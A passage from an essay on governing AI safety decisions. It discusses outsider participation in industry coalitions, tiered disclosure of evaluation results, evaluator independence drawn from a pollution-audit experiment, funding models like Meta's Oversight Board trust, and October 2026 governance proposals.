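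The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining can leave. A charity with other funding and a public following has that advantage, while one that needs the coalition's grants does not. But a threat to leave works only once, and the coalition may find a more agreeable replacement.

Outsiders can also influence a company by means other than participation. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the public must be able to contest how companies define its interest, because no agreed definition exists. A right to challenge a decision and get a reasoned answer would help people whom no coalition invites. It would also give outside critics a firmer basis for criticism than a press release. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* similarly finds voluntary experiments with public deliberation insufficient and wants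 companies to build public input into their decisions. Its writers run a deliberation platform, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but an assembly does have little power if the company can ignore its answer.

### Delay, leaks and lack of expertise

Companies have three practical objections to letting outsiders in, and each calls for a different remedy.

Delay is a serious problem when a new jailbreak is spreading and a vote takes two weeks. A coalition could let companies add a safeguard immediately and tell the outsiders afterwards, but require their consent before anyone weakens or removes one. Delay would then mostly affect changes that increase risk. A safeguard can also do harm, for example by blocking a doctor's questions about poisons, so the coalition would need a quick appeal process.

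Leaks are a reason to give different people different information. A coalition might use three tiers:

| Who | What they see | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The rule, the overall result and the reasons for the decision | Criticise it, or take the criticism to legislators |
| Outside directors under confidentiality agreements | Detailed results, disagreements among testers, and requests from officials | Vote, and publish a dissent without the dangerous details |
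| A few evaluators with security clearance | Prompts, methods and classified evidence about attackers | Check the tests and report to the directors |

Security clearance has its own drawbacks. The government decides who gets it and may revoke a critic's. The United States also rarely grants it to foreigners, so a system that relied on clearance would exclude most of the people the first argument was meant to include. Confidentiality agreements are enough for trade secrets and many test results, so the third tier should be small.

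A coalition can make up for some of the missing detail by publishing its reasons. Without revealing the test questions, it could announce that a model had failed a biological test, that the developer had added a filter, and that two of nine directors still opposed release. Shared reporting rules would help readers compare such announcements. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out principles meant to apply to developers, government agencies and independent researchers.

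The complaint that outsiders lack expertise is often true. Few consumer groups could judge a test of a model's knowledge of viruses. But frontier developers may know equally little about how a benefits office treats people who speak a minority language. Upreti argues that users and local groups can detect harms that developers overlook, particularly harms tied to language, region or tradition. Coalitions therefore have good reason to choose outsiders according to the subject, but less reason to let companies decide which subjects count as safety. Gondwe makes this criticism of Google's plan, which would create a new institution for frontier risks but leave most everyday harms to existing law.

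### Company money and independence

A charity may be unable to afford to take part without AI companies' money, but accepting it may lead the charity to soften its criticism, perhaps without noticing.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution auditors, who face a similar conflict of interest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

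The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. The auditors were businesses, and a charity with a cause and a reputation to protect might resist pressure better. Still, the result suggests that an honest evaluator needs protection from the company it evaluates, including from the company's power to choose a different evaluator next time. Refusing payment, as METR does, does not remove that power.

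Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over posts on Meta's platforms, offers another model. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that an AI company's overseers need:

- decisions that bind the company, and public replies to recommendations that don't;
- money that the company cannot take back when it dislikes a decision;
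- control over their own membership, with members from different regions and cultures.

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust, so it can't immediately cut off the Board's funding over an unwelcome ruling, but it can decide whether to add money when the trust runs low. An AI coalition with several members could do better by charging each developer a fixed levy for, say, five years and letting an independent committee distribute the money. No single company could then cut off a critic's funding, though the members together could still refuse to renew the levy.

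Foundations also favor some concerns over others. One that worries about human extinction will tend to support groups that share its worry, and a group concerned with wages may find no donor. If groups published all their sources of income, readers could take this into account. Having several donors would help more, because no single donor could then close a group down by withdrawing its money.

### Proposals from October 2026

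In October 2026 Austin argued that any structure for governing AI must at least be "representative, transparent, and accountable", and that the planned Standards Authority lacks public supervision. Two of the letters Pielemeier compared appeared the same month. In *Trust Needs Evidence*, which researchers at Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations developed, 141 academics, company staff, officials and civil society leaders called for shared standards that would make evaluations comparable across countries. The 84 signatories of *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* wanted inclusive, coordinated efforts to ensure oversight and accountability.

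Hardly anyone opposes these aims in general, but people disagree about the details. A representative board for the Standards Authority might need members from several continents, unions, rights groups, and both small and large developers. It could easily have 25 members, most of whom would need others to explain the tests. A smaller technical board that had to respond to a separate public assembly would avoid this problem, but the assembly would need some power over the board, such as the right to send a rule back once.

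Transparency raises the security problem again, which tiers can reduce but not remove. Accountability requires someone who can remove the decision-makers. If the companies can remove outside directors, those directors are not independent, but if nobody can, they may stop listening to the people they claim to speak for. Letting organised groups elect and recall their own directors would address this problem better than having the existing board choose them, but it would favour the groups with the most members or the best lists of voters.

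*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework of "Democracy Levels" for judging how far an AI organisation has moved towards democratic decisions. If the founders of the Standards Authority promised to make its decisions more democratic, this scale could help outsiders hold it to that promise. The founders would find it easiest to commit before choosing the first directors, because each seat added for an outsider afterwards would dilute the existing directors' votes.
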